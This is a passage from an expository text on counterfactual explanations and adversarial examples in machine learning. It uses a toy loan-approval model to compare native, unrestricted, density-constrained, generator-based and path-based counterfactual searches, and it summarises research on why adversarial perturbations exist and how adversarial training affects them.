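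With two features, every pair in the loan data would count as good, so we set the limit at one difference. That leaves two pairs, B with F and E with G. The query (3, 4) is closer to E than to B, and E and G differ only in income. The method keeps the query's savings of 4, takes G's income of 7, and gets (7, 4). This point scores 2, so the model approves it. The applicant learns that more income alone would be enough, which they could not have learned from any of the three native candidates.

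The method fails for case A, at (1, 2). An income of 9 would get A the loan, but the highest income among the approved cases is 7, so the method never tries it.

On the five datasets, steps 1 to 4 raised the share of queries with a good counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%, and step 5 raised it to almost 94%. Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, later used many pairs per query instead of one, which nearly doubled coverage on average across ten datasets and brought it above 80% in each. Brughmans and colleagues got weaker results when they reimplemented the 2020 method and ran it on their 40 datasets. It found a counterfactual for 63% of queries to the neural networks and 48% of those to the random forests. The success rate evidently depends a good deal on the data and on details such as the matching tolerance.

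NICE, the method of Brughmans and colleagues, can't run out of candidates in this way. It starts from the query and copies in values from the nearest unlike neighbour, one feature at a time, until the prediction changes. At worst it copies every value and returns the neighbour. For q, copying F's savings gives (3, 6), which the model still refuses, so NICE copies the income too and returns F. For case D, at (9, 1), the nearest approved case is G, and copying only G's savings gives (9, 5), which the model approves.

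Neither (7, 4) nor (9, 5) is in the lender's records. Smyth and Keane call such examples endogenous, meaning that every value comes from a real case. The combination may still be impossible, as when an age of 19 comes from one applicant and 30 years with the same employer comes from another.

### How extra features spread the data out

Good native counterfactuals are rare partly because data become sparse as features are added. Suppose n cases are spread evenly over d features, each with a range of 1. A box with sides of length s has volume s^d and contains n · s^d cases on average. For it to contain one case, s must be n^(−1/d). With a million cases:

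| Features | Side of a box containing one case on average | Cases needed for a side of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 0.87 | 10^100 |

With 100 features, the box must cover 87% of the range of every feature. Collecting more data barely helps, since a billion cases would only reduce this to 81%. A counterfactual needs a slightly larger box, because the box must contain a case with a different prediction.

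When a search is limited to the training set, features the model ignores can largely determine which case is nearest. Suppose the lender also records 98 such features, each spread evenly from 0 to 10. Two random values on this scale have an average squared difference of 100/6, so the distance to F, a real person with their own values for all 98, grows from 2.83 to about √(8 + 98 · 100/6), or 40. A search over all inputs avoids this problem because it can keep the query's values for the ignored features, so the nearest approved input is still 2 units away.

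This also limits the use of native counterfactuals for measuring distance to the decision boundary. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) approximates that distance by the distance to the nearest correctly classified case of another class. In the two-feature example, the approximation gives 2.83 for a true distance of 2, but with the extra features it gives about 40. The paper's test is meant for data with few features, where the approximation is more reasonable.

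The table is too pessimistic because real data are not spread evenly. Features are often related, so the cases lie close to a manifold with fewer dimensions than there are features, and their spacing depends mainly on the manifold's dimension. Still, Poché and colleagues accept that low density keeps natural counterfactuals from being close and sparse. For data with many features, they see a choice between real examples, which are simple and plausible, and generated ones, which are closer and sparser but require a second model to explain the first.

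### Different prediction or different label?

The loan model classifies every training case correctly, so "unlike" could refer to either the prediction or the ground-truth label. The two can differ when a model misclassifies a training case, and definitions in the literature vary. The What-If Tool compares predictions, as does *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025). *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) looks for a training case whose label differs from the query's prediction, and *DisCERN* (2021) compares class labels. Brughmans and colleagues require a different prediction that is also correct.

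Suppose the loan data changes in one of two ways while the model stays the same. In the first, the lender adds a case J at (4, 6). J has a score of 1, so the model approves it, but its income and savings total only 10, so J defaults. In the second, a clerk mistakenly records that case E repaid.

| Rule for the training case | With J added | With E mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Different prediction | J, at 2.24 | F, at 2.83 |
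| Different label | F, at 2.83 | E, at 1.41 |
| Different prediction, and correct | F, at 2.83 | F, at 2.83 |

E is at a distance of 1.41, but the model approves no input closer than 2. The rule can return E because it compares labels without checking the model's prediction. The model would still refuse an applicant who reached E's income and savings. Comparing labels can therefore produce a false explanation of the model, which is a good reason to put the condition on the prediction.

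J is a true counterfactual because the model approves it, but the lender would be offering a defaulter as an example to follow. Requiring the model's prediction for the counterfactual to be correct rules this out. Brughmans and colleagues also expect this requirement to make explanations last longer, since the model's predictions are more justified in regions where it is right. They checked how often a counterfactual for one of their two models also worked for the other. With the requirement, 94.3% of those found for the neural networks did, against 85.6% for the What-If Tool's search. For the random forests, the figures were 80.9% and 78.7%. The two searches scale numerical features differently, so the requirement may not explain the whole difference.

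Developers can use disagreements between labels and predictions to find labelling errors. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) describes a procedure that does this for the training data of BERT, a language model. It compares BERT's prediction for a new example with the label of the nearest training example, and flags that training example if the two differ. The procedure found most of the errors while flagging few correct labels. A developer who instead ranked the training examples by how badly the model fitted them would have to check about 65% of the data to do as well.

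### Distance in a hidden layer

Nearest neighbours also change when the distance compares values from a network's last hidden layer. If g(x) is the list of those values for the input x, the distance becomes

d(q, x) = ‖g(q) − g(x)‖.

Poché and colleagues trace this choice to Caruana and co-workers, who wanted similarity to take the model into account. Inputs that the network treats alike are close by this measure, even if they look very different to a person.

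The loan model has no hidden layer, but we can treat its score as a hidden layer with a single value. The distance from q to F is then |−10 − 4| = 14, and G and H are both at distance 16. F is again the nearest, but it is now the nearest for every refused applicant, because the approved case with the lowest score is always the closest to a negative score. F is therefore also the nearest for case D, which has an income of 9 and savings of 1, although G is much more similar to D and matching F would mean lowering D's income by 4 points. This measure also puts an applicant at (7, 1) at distance zero from q, because both score −10.

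A real hidden layer has many values and loses less information, but users may still not see why two cases count as close. Poché and colleagues give the example of two red, round objects that a person matches by colour while the model matches them by shape. One alternative they describe compares cases by how much each feature contributes to the prediction. In the loan model, the contributions are 3 times income and 4 times savings. This comparison keeps the two features separate, so D's nearest approved case is G.

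### Are real cases plausible by definition?

Poché and colleagues, Smyth and Keane, and Brughmans and colleagues all call real cases plausible by definition. This is true if "plausible" means only that the case is in the data, but data contain mistakes. Brughmans and colleagues' example of an implausible counterfactual is the advice to wait until the age of 140. If a clerk mistyped an applicant's age of 40 as 140, that record is in the training set, and the search may return it.

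Outliers, cases unlike most of the others, are a more common problem. Dutta and colleagues tested counterfactuals with the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. They scored each inlier as +1 and each outlier as −1. On HELOC, the native counterfactuals averaged 0.81 or 0.69, depending on the distance measure, so the test flagged about 10% or 15% of them as outliers. It flagged between 18% and 32% of the counterfactuals from the two unrestricted methods. Real cases were flagged less often, but using them did not guarantee that a counterfactual would pass the test.

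An outlier can be a valid case and the right example for an unusual query. Suppose a retired applicant with no income and savings of 7 is refused, and the records include an approved retiree at (0, 9). That case may be rare, but it is closer to the applicant than H and easier to learn from. Mislabelled or ambiguous cases are a bigger problem for methods that choose the training cases with the most influence on the model than for nearest-neighbour search, which returns a bad case only for queries close to it. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues observe in *AIDE* that influence-based methods tend to return such cases as explanations for any query, because these cases strongly affect the decision boundary.

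Comparisons between methods can also favour real cases. In experiments by Brughmans and colleagues, unaltered training cases came first or tied for first on every ranked measure of plausibility. But one measure is how accurately an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs, can rebuild the example, and the autoencoder had been trained on those same cases.

Finally, a case can be realistic without being a realistic alternative for the person asking. The woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours with a full meal may well be a real entry in the blood alcohol data, but the man who wants to drive home cannot become her. Similarly, F shows that someone with an income of 5 and savings of 6 once applied for a loan, but not that the applicant at (3, 4) could raise both by 2.

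## Searching every possible input: adversarial perturbations

For the applicant at (3, 4), a search limited to the training set can return only the figures of past applicants. A search over every point in the square finds (4.2, 5.6), which is 2 units away. The perturbation is the difference between the two points, 1.2 more income and 1.6 more savings, and anyone comparing the two applications would notice it. With photographs, the same kind of search usually finds an image that looks identical to the original.

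Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this for networks that recognise objects and handwritten digits, and called the altered images adversarial examples. They looked for the smallest change that moves an image into a class chosen in advance. With r for the change, l for the chosen class and m for the number of pixel values, their problem is:

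minimise ‖r‖ over all r with h(q + r) = l and q + r in [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖ is the Euclidean length of r, so q + r is the nearest image to q that the network puts in class l. Szegedy and colleagues started from correctly classified images, so l was always a wrong class. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich.

The condition on q + r keeps each pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), so even this supposedly unrestricted search has a search set, a box with one dimension for each pixel value. The square in the loan example is also a box, and its limits can change which point is nearest. An applicant at (10, 0) scores −5, and the nearest point on the decision boundary is (10.6, 0.8), 1 unit away. But income cannot exceed 10, so the nearest approved applicant in the square is (10, 1.25), 1.25 units away.

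### The smallest change and the fixed radius

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the prediction at all:

minimise ‖r‖ over all r with h(q + r) ≠ h(q)

This version has no box and no chosen class. For a linear classifier with two classes, the solution is the projection from the loan example, so r = (1.2, 1.6) for the query. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the length of the smallest change the classifier's robustness at that input. The changes they found for GoogLeNet, another object classifier, averaged 0.19% of the image's length when the image is treated as a list of pixel values.

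Much of the literature fixes a radius instead. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, accept any r that meets two conditions:

h(q + r) ≠ y and ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct class of q and ε is the radius. The length is often measured by the maximum norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A common radius is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps from black to full brightness.

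Szegedy and colleagues and *DeepFool* both define the perturbation as the solution to an argmin problem, a shortest change that gives the required prediction. The fixed-radius definition tests each change separately and minimises nothing, so it may accept no changes, one, or infinitely many. In the loan example with Euclidean distance, no change passes at a radius of 1.5, and only the move to (4.2, 5.6) passes at a radius of exactly 2. At a radius of 3, a move to any approved point within 3 of q passes, including (3, 6.5) and the real case F, and the definition ranks none above the others.

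F would repay, so the model is right to approve it. The fixed-radius definition still counts the move to F as adversarial, because it applies the query's correct class to every point within the radius. This makes sense only if the radius is too small for the true class to change. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a condition for the linear case that takes the true classes into account. A misleading change exists if the input is farther from the true boundary than from the model's boundary. The query meets this condition because it is 2.12 from the true boundary and 2 from the model's. For example, the applicant at (4.2, 5.6) gets the loan and then defaults.

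A search within a fixed radius needs another way to choose among the accepted changes, and commonly looks for a change that makes the model's error large. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of search methods, reports that aiming for a confident error favours larger changes, while aiming for a small change gives up confidence. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that, with a radius of 8/255, the largest change was exactly 8/255 for every combination of model and dataset.

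*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) explains one reason to fix a radius, which is that the exact smallest change is hard to find for a deep network. But the smallest change is more informative because it covers every radius. If its length is 2, an adversarial perturbation exists for every radius from 2 upwards and for none below. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this to plot a model's robust accuracy against the radius. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the radius. The curves of two models can cross, so one model may be more robust at a small radius and less robust at a large one. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 classifiers of small images at different Euclidean radii, 17 of them moved by at least five places.

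### Why the nearest image looks the same

Consider a linear classifier for images of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values. An image is then a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the score is 10 points short of a different prediction. Raise each value that has a positive weight by δ, and lower each value that has a negative weight by δ. Every value then adds 0.01 · δ to the score, and together they add

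150,528 · 0.01 · δ ≈ 1,505 · δ.

This reaches 10 when δ is about 0.0066, or 1.7 grey levels out of 255. Image files store whole levels, but changing every value by 2 levels would raise the score by 11.8, which is enough. Because of the box, a value already at 0 or 1 may be unable to move in the required direction, and the others must then move slightly more.

The projection formula gives the same answer. The length of the weight vector is 0.01 · √150,528, or about 3.88, so the distance to the boundary is 10 / 3.88, or 2.58. The loan applicant had to move a similar distance, 2 units, but that change was divided between two features rather than 150,528.

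Euclidean distance favours this kind of change because it squares each difference, which makes one large difference cost more than many small ones. The same 10 points can come from fewer values:

| Values changed | Change to each, in grey levels | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 255 | 31.6 |
| 10,000 | 25.5 | 10 |
| 150,528 | 1.7 | 2.58 |

A thousand specks switched between black and full brightness are easy to see, but the image with the specks is 12 times as far from the original as the one with a faint change everywhere. Counting the features changed reverses the order, so the image with the specks is nearest. Under Manhattan distance, all three images are equally far from the original. The nearest image therefore looks unchanged partly because of how the search measures distance.

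The direction of the change matters as much as its size. If each value moved up or down by 1.7 levels at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.03 instead of 10. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a small network for handwritten digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the network misclassify every digit. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits. For AlexNet, the adversarial changes averaged 0.0065 per value, which happens to be close to the change in the linear example.

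Changes at a fixed radius can be easier to see, because nothing makes the search stop early. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* used LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, to score its altered images. Changes of up to 8/255 had an average score of 0.067. Cropping two pixels and resizing the image gave 0.074, while saving it again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. The change was visible on close inspection in a minority of the images.

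### Rival accounts of why such images exist

The calculation shows how small changes can add up, but it doesn't explain why training should produce a classifier with another class so close to almost every image. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" of the input space. Such images would almost never appear in a test set, yet one would lie near virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. This fits the experiments with noise, in which random changes rarely caused an error even though an adversarial example was always close.

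Another of their experiments is harder to explain if the pockets are accidental. They split the digits in half and trained a network on each half. They then made adversarial changes for one network, enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel and gave the altered digits to the other. It misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. If the pockets were accidents of training, a network trained on different data would probably not share so many of them.

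In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute adversarial examples to linearity. They generalise the pixel calculation: as the number of input values grows, the total effect on the score can grow even if the largest change to any one value stays the same. A linear model with enough inputs can therefore have adversarial examples, and in their view deep networks are close enough to linear for the same to happen. The digit experiments give this some support, since the least regularised linear classifier needed an average change of 0.062, about the same as the 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers.

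The argument assumes that the score gap stays fixed as the number of pixels grows. If the gap grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the change needed per value stays the same. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that some experiments found linear classifiers that did not have the problem.

Direct measurements also count against strict linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they follow one linear formula within each small region of the input space and switch to another at its edge. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and that the line between them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction.

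In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested how far a linear approximation stays accurate in trained image networks. For at least 94% of images, the approximation was off by more than 10% before a change in a random direction reached one grey level. If the approximation were exact, a single step to the estimated boundary would change every prediction. In four classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the step changed between 8.5% and 39.4% of predictions, but it typically moved the scores by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. So deep networks are not linear even over these short distances, but the linear estimate is good enough to explain much of why the boundary is near.

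Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, look to the position of the boundary. A boundary can classify the data correctly and still pass very close to them if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the lender also records the central bank's interest rate on the day of each application, and the rate was 5 for every past case. Nothing in the data then determines how much weight the rate should have. With a weight of 100, the score would be

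3 · income + 4 · savings + 100 · (rate − 5) − 35,

and every past case would keep its old score. But the query could now reach approval with a rise of 0.1 in the rate and almost no change in income or savings. The distance to the boundary would fall from 2 to 0.1.

If this account is right, penalising large weights during training should move the boundary away from the data. It did so for the linear digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues. As they strengthened the penalty, the average change needed rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, but test error also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images with their correct labels, also removes the tilt. It supports this with the observation that the adversarial examples of such networks lie closer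 to the data manifold.

In the interest-rate example, the weight of 100 was an accident. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that networks often rely on such directions because they help with prediction. The paper attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but that people cannot interpret and a small change can reverse. If the interest rate had varied by a few hundredths and those differences had predicted repayment, a large weight on the rate would have made the model more accurate, but the boundary would still have been very close.

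To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered images until a network put them in other classes, relabelled them with those classes, and trained a new network only on these images. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still did well on unaltered images, so the changes must have contained information about the classes. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a companion result in which removing non-robust features from the training images made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate. The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on different data can learn the same useful pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) criticizes the account but accepts this explanation.

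*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies "adversarial bugs", which fool a network without adding or removing a non-robust feature (a useful but brittle pattern). It also finds non-robust features in datasets that earlier work had supposedly cleared of them, which makes the removal experiment harder to interpret. Non-robust features therefore seem to account for many adversarial examples but not all, and accidental tilting could account for some of the rest.

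Salvatore and colleagues offer a newer geometric explanation of adversarial perturbations. They measured the region of inputs that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For a standard classifier of small images with 3,072 values each, the region extended in about 3,060 dimensions, while real images of a class varied in only 10 to 20. A region that extends in almost every direction will pass close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. This is a correlation, so the lower dimension could be a result of robust training rather than the cause of robustness.

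### How small the changes are in recent classifiers

Szymkowiak and colleagues estimated the distance from an image to the nearest boundary for standard ImageNet classifiers, treating each classifier as linear around the image. The median over 1,000 photographs was between 0.06 and 0.13 grey levels per value, depending on the classifier. This is smaller than the error from rounding pixel values to whole levels, which is about 0.29 levels. The change that alters the prediction is somewhat larger than the estimate, since one step was usually not enough. Ordinary image files can store only whole levels. Restricting the search to such images leaves fewer candidates, so the nearest one may be farther away.

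Adversarial training makes small changes much less effective. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard classifier correctly labelled 94.78% of unaltered images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but its robust accuracy was 0% at a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm. One of the most robust classifiers in their comparison had a robust accuracy of 71.07% at the same radius.

ImageNet is harder. Scionis and colleagues tested ten adversarially trained classifiers at half that radius, 4/255, and found robust accuracies from 27.2% to 54.1%. For just over half of the photographs, no search found a change of up to 4 grey levels per value that misled the best classifier. All these percentages are upper limits, because a better search might find misleading changes that these searches missed.

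Szymkowiak and colleagues also found that adversarial training, at its strongest setting, made a network's predicted response to a tiny random change about 41 times smaller. In the pixel calculation, dividing every weight by 41 while keeping the gap at 10 would raise the necessary change from 1.7 to about 70 grey levels. Real networks gain less, partly because training can also shrink the gap.

The protection also depends on the distance used in training. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Scionis and colleagues ranked, the one most robust to changes in a limited number of values had been trained against such changes, but its robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm was 0%.

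## Between the two extremes: plausible and reachable inputs

The applicant at (3, 4) has two counterfactuals: the real case F, at a distance of 2.83, and the invented point (4.2, 5.6), at a distance of 2. Many methods fall between these two extremes by allowing invented applicants only if they meet a condition.

Suppose an applicant must lie within 0.5 of a training case. The search set is then eight discs, one around each case. The discs around the five refused cases contain no approved point, since even E, the closest of the five to the decision boundary, is 0.6 away from it. The model approves every point in the disc around F, and the one nearest to the query lies on the straight line between them:

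(5, 6) − (0.35, 0.35) = (4.65, 5.65)

Its distance from q is 2.83 − 0.5 = 2.33, which is between the distances of the two earlier answers. Its income and savings add up to 10.3, so this applicant would repay.

The result depends heavily on the radius. At 0.6, the disc around E touches the boundary at (4.36, 5.48), which is 2.01 from the query, and an applicant there would default. At 0.64, the disc includes (4.2, 5.6) and the condition no longer has any effect. The query also fails the condition, because its nearest training case is 1.41 away. The query describes a real applicant, so a condition built from a few cases can reject inputs that occur in practice.

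### Inputs in dense regions

A more general condition uses density, which measures how concentrated the data are around a point. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, add a density threshold δ to the constrained search:

minimise d(q, x) over all x with h(x) = y′ and p(x, y′) ≥ δ

Here y′ is the desired class and p(x, y′) is the density at x of cases that really belong to it. The method estimates this density with a mixture of bell-shaped curves. The points where the sum of the curves exceeds a threshold can form a shape that is hard to search, so the method uses only the highest curve at each point, which makes the search set a collection of ellipsoids. It searches each ellipsoid separately and keeps the nearest result. Because the highest curve never exceeds the sum, any point that passes the threshold this way also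 passes it under the full mixture.

With identical round curves centred on the training cases, this becomes the fixed-radius condition, except that Artelt and Hammer use only cases from the desired class. That would exclude the disc around E. At a radius of 0.6, the answer would then be (4.58, 5.58), next to F, and the applicant would still repay.

Artelt and Hammer tested the method on five small datasets with two kinds of classifier. For handwritten digits, most of the unrestricted counterfactuals still looked like the original digit, while most of the restricted ones looked like the requested digit but were about three times as far from the original. They judged this by eye and note that it does not replace a user study. They also set a strict threshold, the median density of the training cases in the desired class, so about half of those real cases would have failed it.

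They also prove that if a classifier makes no errors, the condition on the prediction is redundant. Every point that is dense in the desired class already gets the right prediction, so the counterfactual depends only on the data. A weaker version needs the classifier to be right only at the query and at the nearest dense point of every other class. In the experiments, the two classifiers gave different unrestricted counterfactuals for the digits but almost identical restricted ones.

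Artelt and Hammer welcome this because it simplifies the search, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to understand the model. Suppose the lender replaced its model with the true repayment rule and approved anyone whose income and savings total more than 10. The unrestricted counterfactual would move from (4.2, 5.6) to just beyond (4.5, 5.5). The one within 0.5 of a training case would stay at (4.65, 5.65), so it would give the applicant the same explanation for both models even though their boundaries differ.

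### Outputs of a generative model

Density is hard to estimate for data with many features, such as images. A generative model avoids the need to estimate it by learning to produce realistic examples. The model turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an input g(z), and the search set contains every input the model can produce.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, start from a density condition, p(x) > γ, and replace it with a search over latent codes. Their method, REVISE, works as follows:

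1. Convert the query into a latent code with an encoder trained alongside the generator.
2. Change the code in small steps that reduce the prediction error plus λ times the distance between g(z) and the query.
3. Stop when g(z) gets the desired prediction, and return g(z).

For the loan data, a simple generator could turn a single number z into the applicant (z, z + 1). It would reproduce the query and cases A, E and F exactly, but none of the other cases. Its output scores 7z − 31, so approval starts at z = 4.43, and the counterfactual is (4.43, 5.43), at a distance of 2.02 from the query. The search cannot find (4.2, 5.6) or H because the generator cannot produce them.

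A trained generator can also produce impossible inputs. In one example, Joshi and colleagues show a recommendation that lowers a credit card customer's highest bill of the last six months to about 1,549 but raises their most recent bill to about 2,060. They point out the contradiction and suggest fixing it by searching the original features with explicit constraints.

### Inputs connected to real cases

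A counterfactual may be realistic even if no realistic path leads to it. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) give the example of telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills. Their method therefore looks for a chain of real cases that leads from the query to the counterfactual.

It treats the training cases as points in a network and links two of them if they are no more than ε apart. A link between x and x′ has the length

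−log p((x + x′) / 2) · d(x, x′),

where p is the estimated density at the midpoint, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A step of length 1 costs 0.69 where the density is 0.5 and 3.0 where it is 0.05, so a dense route can be four times as long as a sparse one and still be cheaper. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the cheapest route to a case with the desired prediction, enough confidence and a high enough density.

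With a maximum step of 1.5, FACE gets from the query in the loan example to F in two steps, passing through E and adding one point to both income and savings each time. F is also the native counterfactual, but FACE adds E as a halfway stage. Because FACE always ends at a training case, its answer is never closer to the query in a straight line than the native counterfactual. FACE changes the distance measure as well as the search set.

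Following a chain of real cases can require unnecessary changes, as case D at (9, 1) shows. If the maximum step is 4 and density is ignored, D's shortest route to approval goes through C to G. Income falls from 9 to 6 and then rises to 7, while savings rise from 1 to 5. But D needs only one more point of savings, since the model approves (9, 2). No approved training case has an income above 7, so no chain of real cases can lead to (9, 2).

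Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on a two-dimensional toy dataset and on images of digits, and left real-world data to future work. On the toy dataset, FACE found no counterfactual with a step limit of 0.25 and two neighbours per case. It found a good one with a limit of 0.35 and four neighbours, and what they call a bad one with 0.80 and ten.

Later methods check more of the route than the midpoints. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) describes a strict rule, which requires every point on a step to be dense enough, and a looser one, which requires only the average density to be high enough. If "dense" means within 0.5 of a training case, the step from E to F fails the strict rule because 0.41 of it lies outside both discs. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) instead adds up the negative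 log-likelihood, which is large where data are rare, along the entire route.

Laugel and colleagues use a different kind of connection, which does not involve density. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path joins it to a correctly classified training case without crossing a decision boundary. This excludes isolated regions that the model assigned to a class without evidence. Suppose the lender's model also approved anyone with an income between 3.5 and 4 and savings between 3 and 3.5, although no such applicant had ever received a loan. The unrestricted counterfactual would be (3.5, 3.5), which is 0.71 away. It would be unjustified, because every path from there to F, G or H crosses a region where the model refuses applicants.

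To measure how common such pockets are, they sampled points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified training case of another class. They joined nearby points with the same prediction into chains and checked whether the chains led to a training case. On data about criminal reoffending, 81% of the test cases had at least one unjustified pocket nearby, and on average 26.6% of the counterfactuals sampled were unjustified. On Boston housing data, the figures were 63% and 16% for a random forest but 29% and 6.1% for a support vector classifier, so the type of model matters. When they ran three counterfactual methods on the cases with the most unjustified points nearby, 63% to 100% of the results were justified, depending on the method and dataset.

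The approved applicants in the original loan model form one connected region, so there are no pockets and every counterfactual is justified, including (4.2, 5.6). Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments suggesting that adversarial examples generally meet their condition too.

### Inputs the person can reach

Density is the same for everyone, but what a person can change depends on where they start, so a reachability condition defines a separate search set for each query. Some features must keep their value, and others can move in only one direction, such as age, which can only increase.

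Methods enforce these limits in different ways. FACE deletes links that require an impossible change, such as a change of sex, and can also delete links that a particular person rules out, such as those that require a divorce. Joshi and colleagues propose training the generator to produce the other features given the fixed ones. A search that follows the model's gradient can set the gradient for a fixed feature to zero.

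Suppose the applicant at (3, 4) lives on a fixed pension, so their income must stay at 3. The nearest approved point is then (3, 6.5), which is 2.5 from the applicant but 1.12 from the nearest training case. If the point must also be within 0.5 of a training case, the nearest is (3, 7.5), next to H and 3.5 from the applicant. The earlier answer, (4.65, 5.65), is plausible, but this applicant can't reach it because it requires a higher income.

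Most such rules, like Wachter and colleagues' definition, treat the features as independent. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) admit this about their own rules in *Counterfactual Training*, noting, for example, that older people may also have completed more education. A rule that fixes age but leaves education free can still recommend a change in education that would take years.

### Does plausibility remove the adversarial character?

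Under the stricter definition, an adversarial perturbation must lead to a wrong prediction. The applicant in the query would default, so the counterfactual is adversarial in this sense if the applicant it describes would default too.

| Search set | Nearest approved applicant | Distance | Would repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point in the square | (4.2, 5.6) | 2 | no |
| Connected to a correctly approved case | (4.2, 5.6) | 2 | no |
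| Within 0.6 of a training case | (4.36, 5.48) | 2.01 | no |
| Outputs of the generator (z, z + 1) | (4.43, 5.43) | 2.02 | no |
| Within 0.5 of a training case | (4.65, 5.65) | 2.33 | yes |
| Income fixed at 3 | (3, 6.5) | 2.5 | no |
| Training cases | (5, 6) | 2.83 | yes |
| Income fixed at 3, within 0.5 of a training case | (3, 7.5) | 3.5 | yes |

A plausibility or reachability condition removes the adversarial answer only if it happens to exclude the region where the model wrongly approves applicants. Poyiadzi and colleagues warn that an applicant who follows advice into a region where the model is unreliable will get the loan but may well default.

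*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) studies the same question for images. It defines an on-manifold adversarial example as a realistic image that the network misclassifies even though its original class is still the most likely true class. The loan model has such inputs. An applicant at (9, 2) is approved and would repay. At (9, 1.5), within 0.5 of case D, the applicant would still repay, but the model rejects the application.

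Stutz and colleagues used images of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, plus a synthetic set of letters in 1,000 fonts. They knew exactly how each synthetic image was generated. They first made ordinary adversarial examples by changing pixels. For the synthetic letters, the closest realistic image to an altered one was almost always the original, so the changes were almost perpendicular to the data manifold.

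They then searched on the manifold by changing each coordinate of an image's latent code by at most 0.3. Each class had its own generator, so an altered 5 was supposed to remain a 5. The search succeeded, although these adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were meaningful to people, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

As the training set grew from 250 images to 40,000, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold search fell together, while the success rate of the ordinary search barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply the network's errors on realistic data. The evidence is strongest for the synthetic letters and handwriting. Test error and on-manifold success were less closely linked for clothing, and most of the altered faces were not very realistic because the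 generators were too crude.

A plausibility condition can therefore exclude noise-like changes, but it still allows every realistic input that the classifier gets wrong. Making the classifier more accurate on realistic data reduces the number of such inputs.

### Changing how the search measures distance

Searching latent codes changes which directions are easy to move in, as well as which inputs are available. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the generator's output for a small change in the code. A step along the gradient in the latent space moves the input in the direction

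J Jᵀ ∇f(x)

instead of ∇f(x), the direction in which the score f rises fastest. Directions in which the generator hardly varies its output almost disappear.

The previous section's model, which puts a weight of 100 on the interest rate, shows the effect. A free search reaches approval by raising the rate by about 0.1. Suppose a generator varies income and savings normally but varies the rate only a hundredth as much. The search direction changes from (3, 4, 100) to (3, 4, 0.01), and the query now reaches approval with 1.15 more income, 1.54 more savings and a rise of only 0.004 in the rate.

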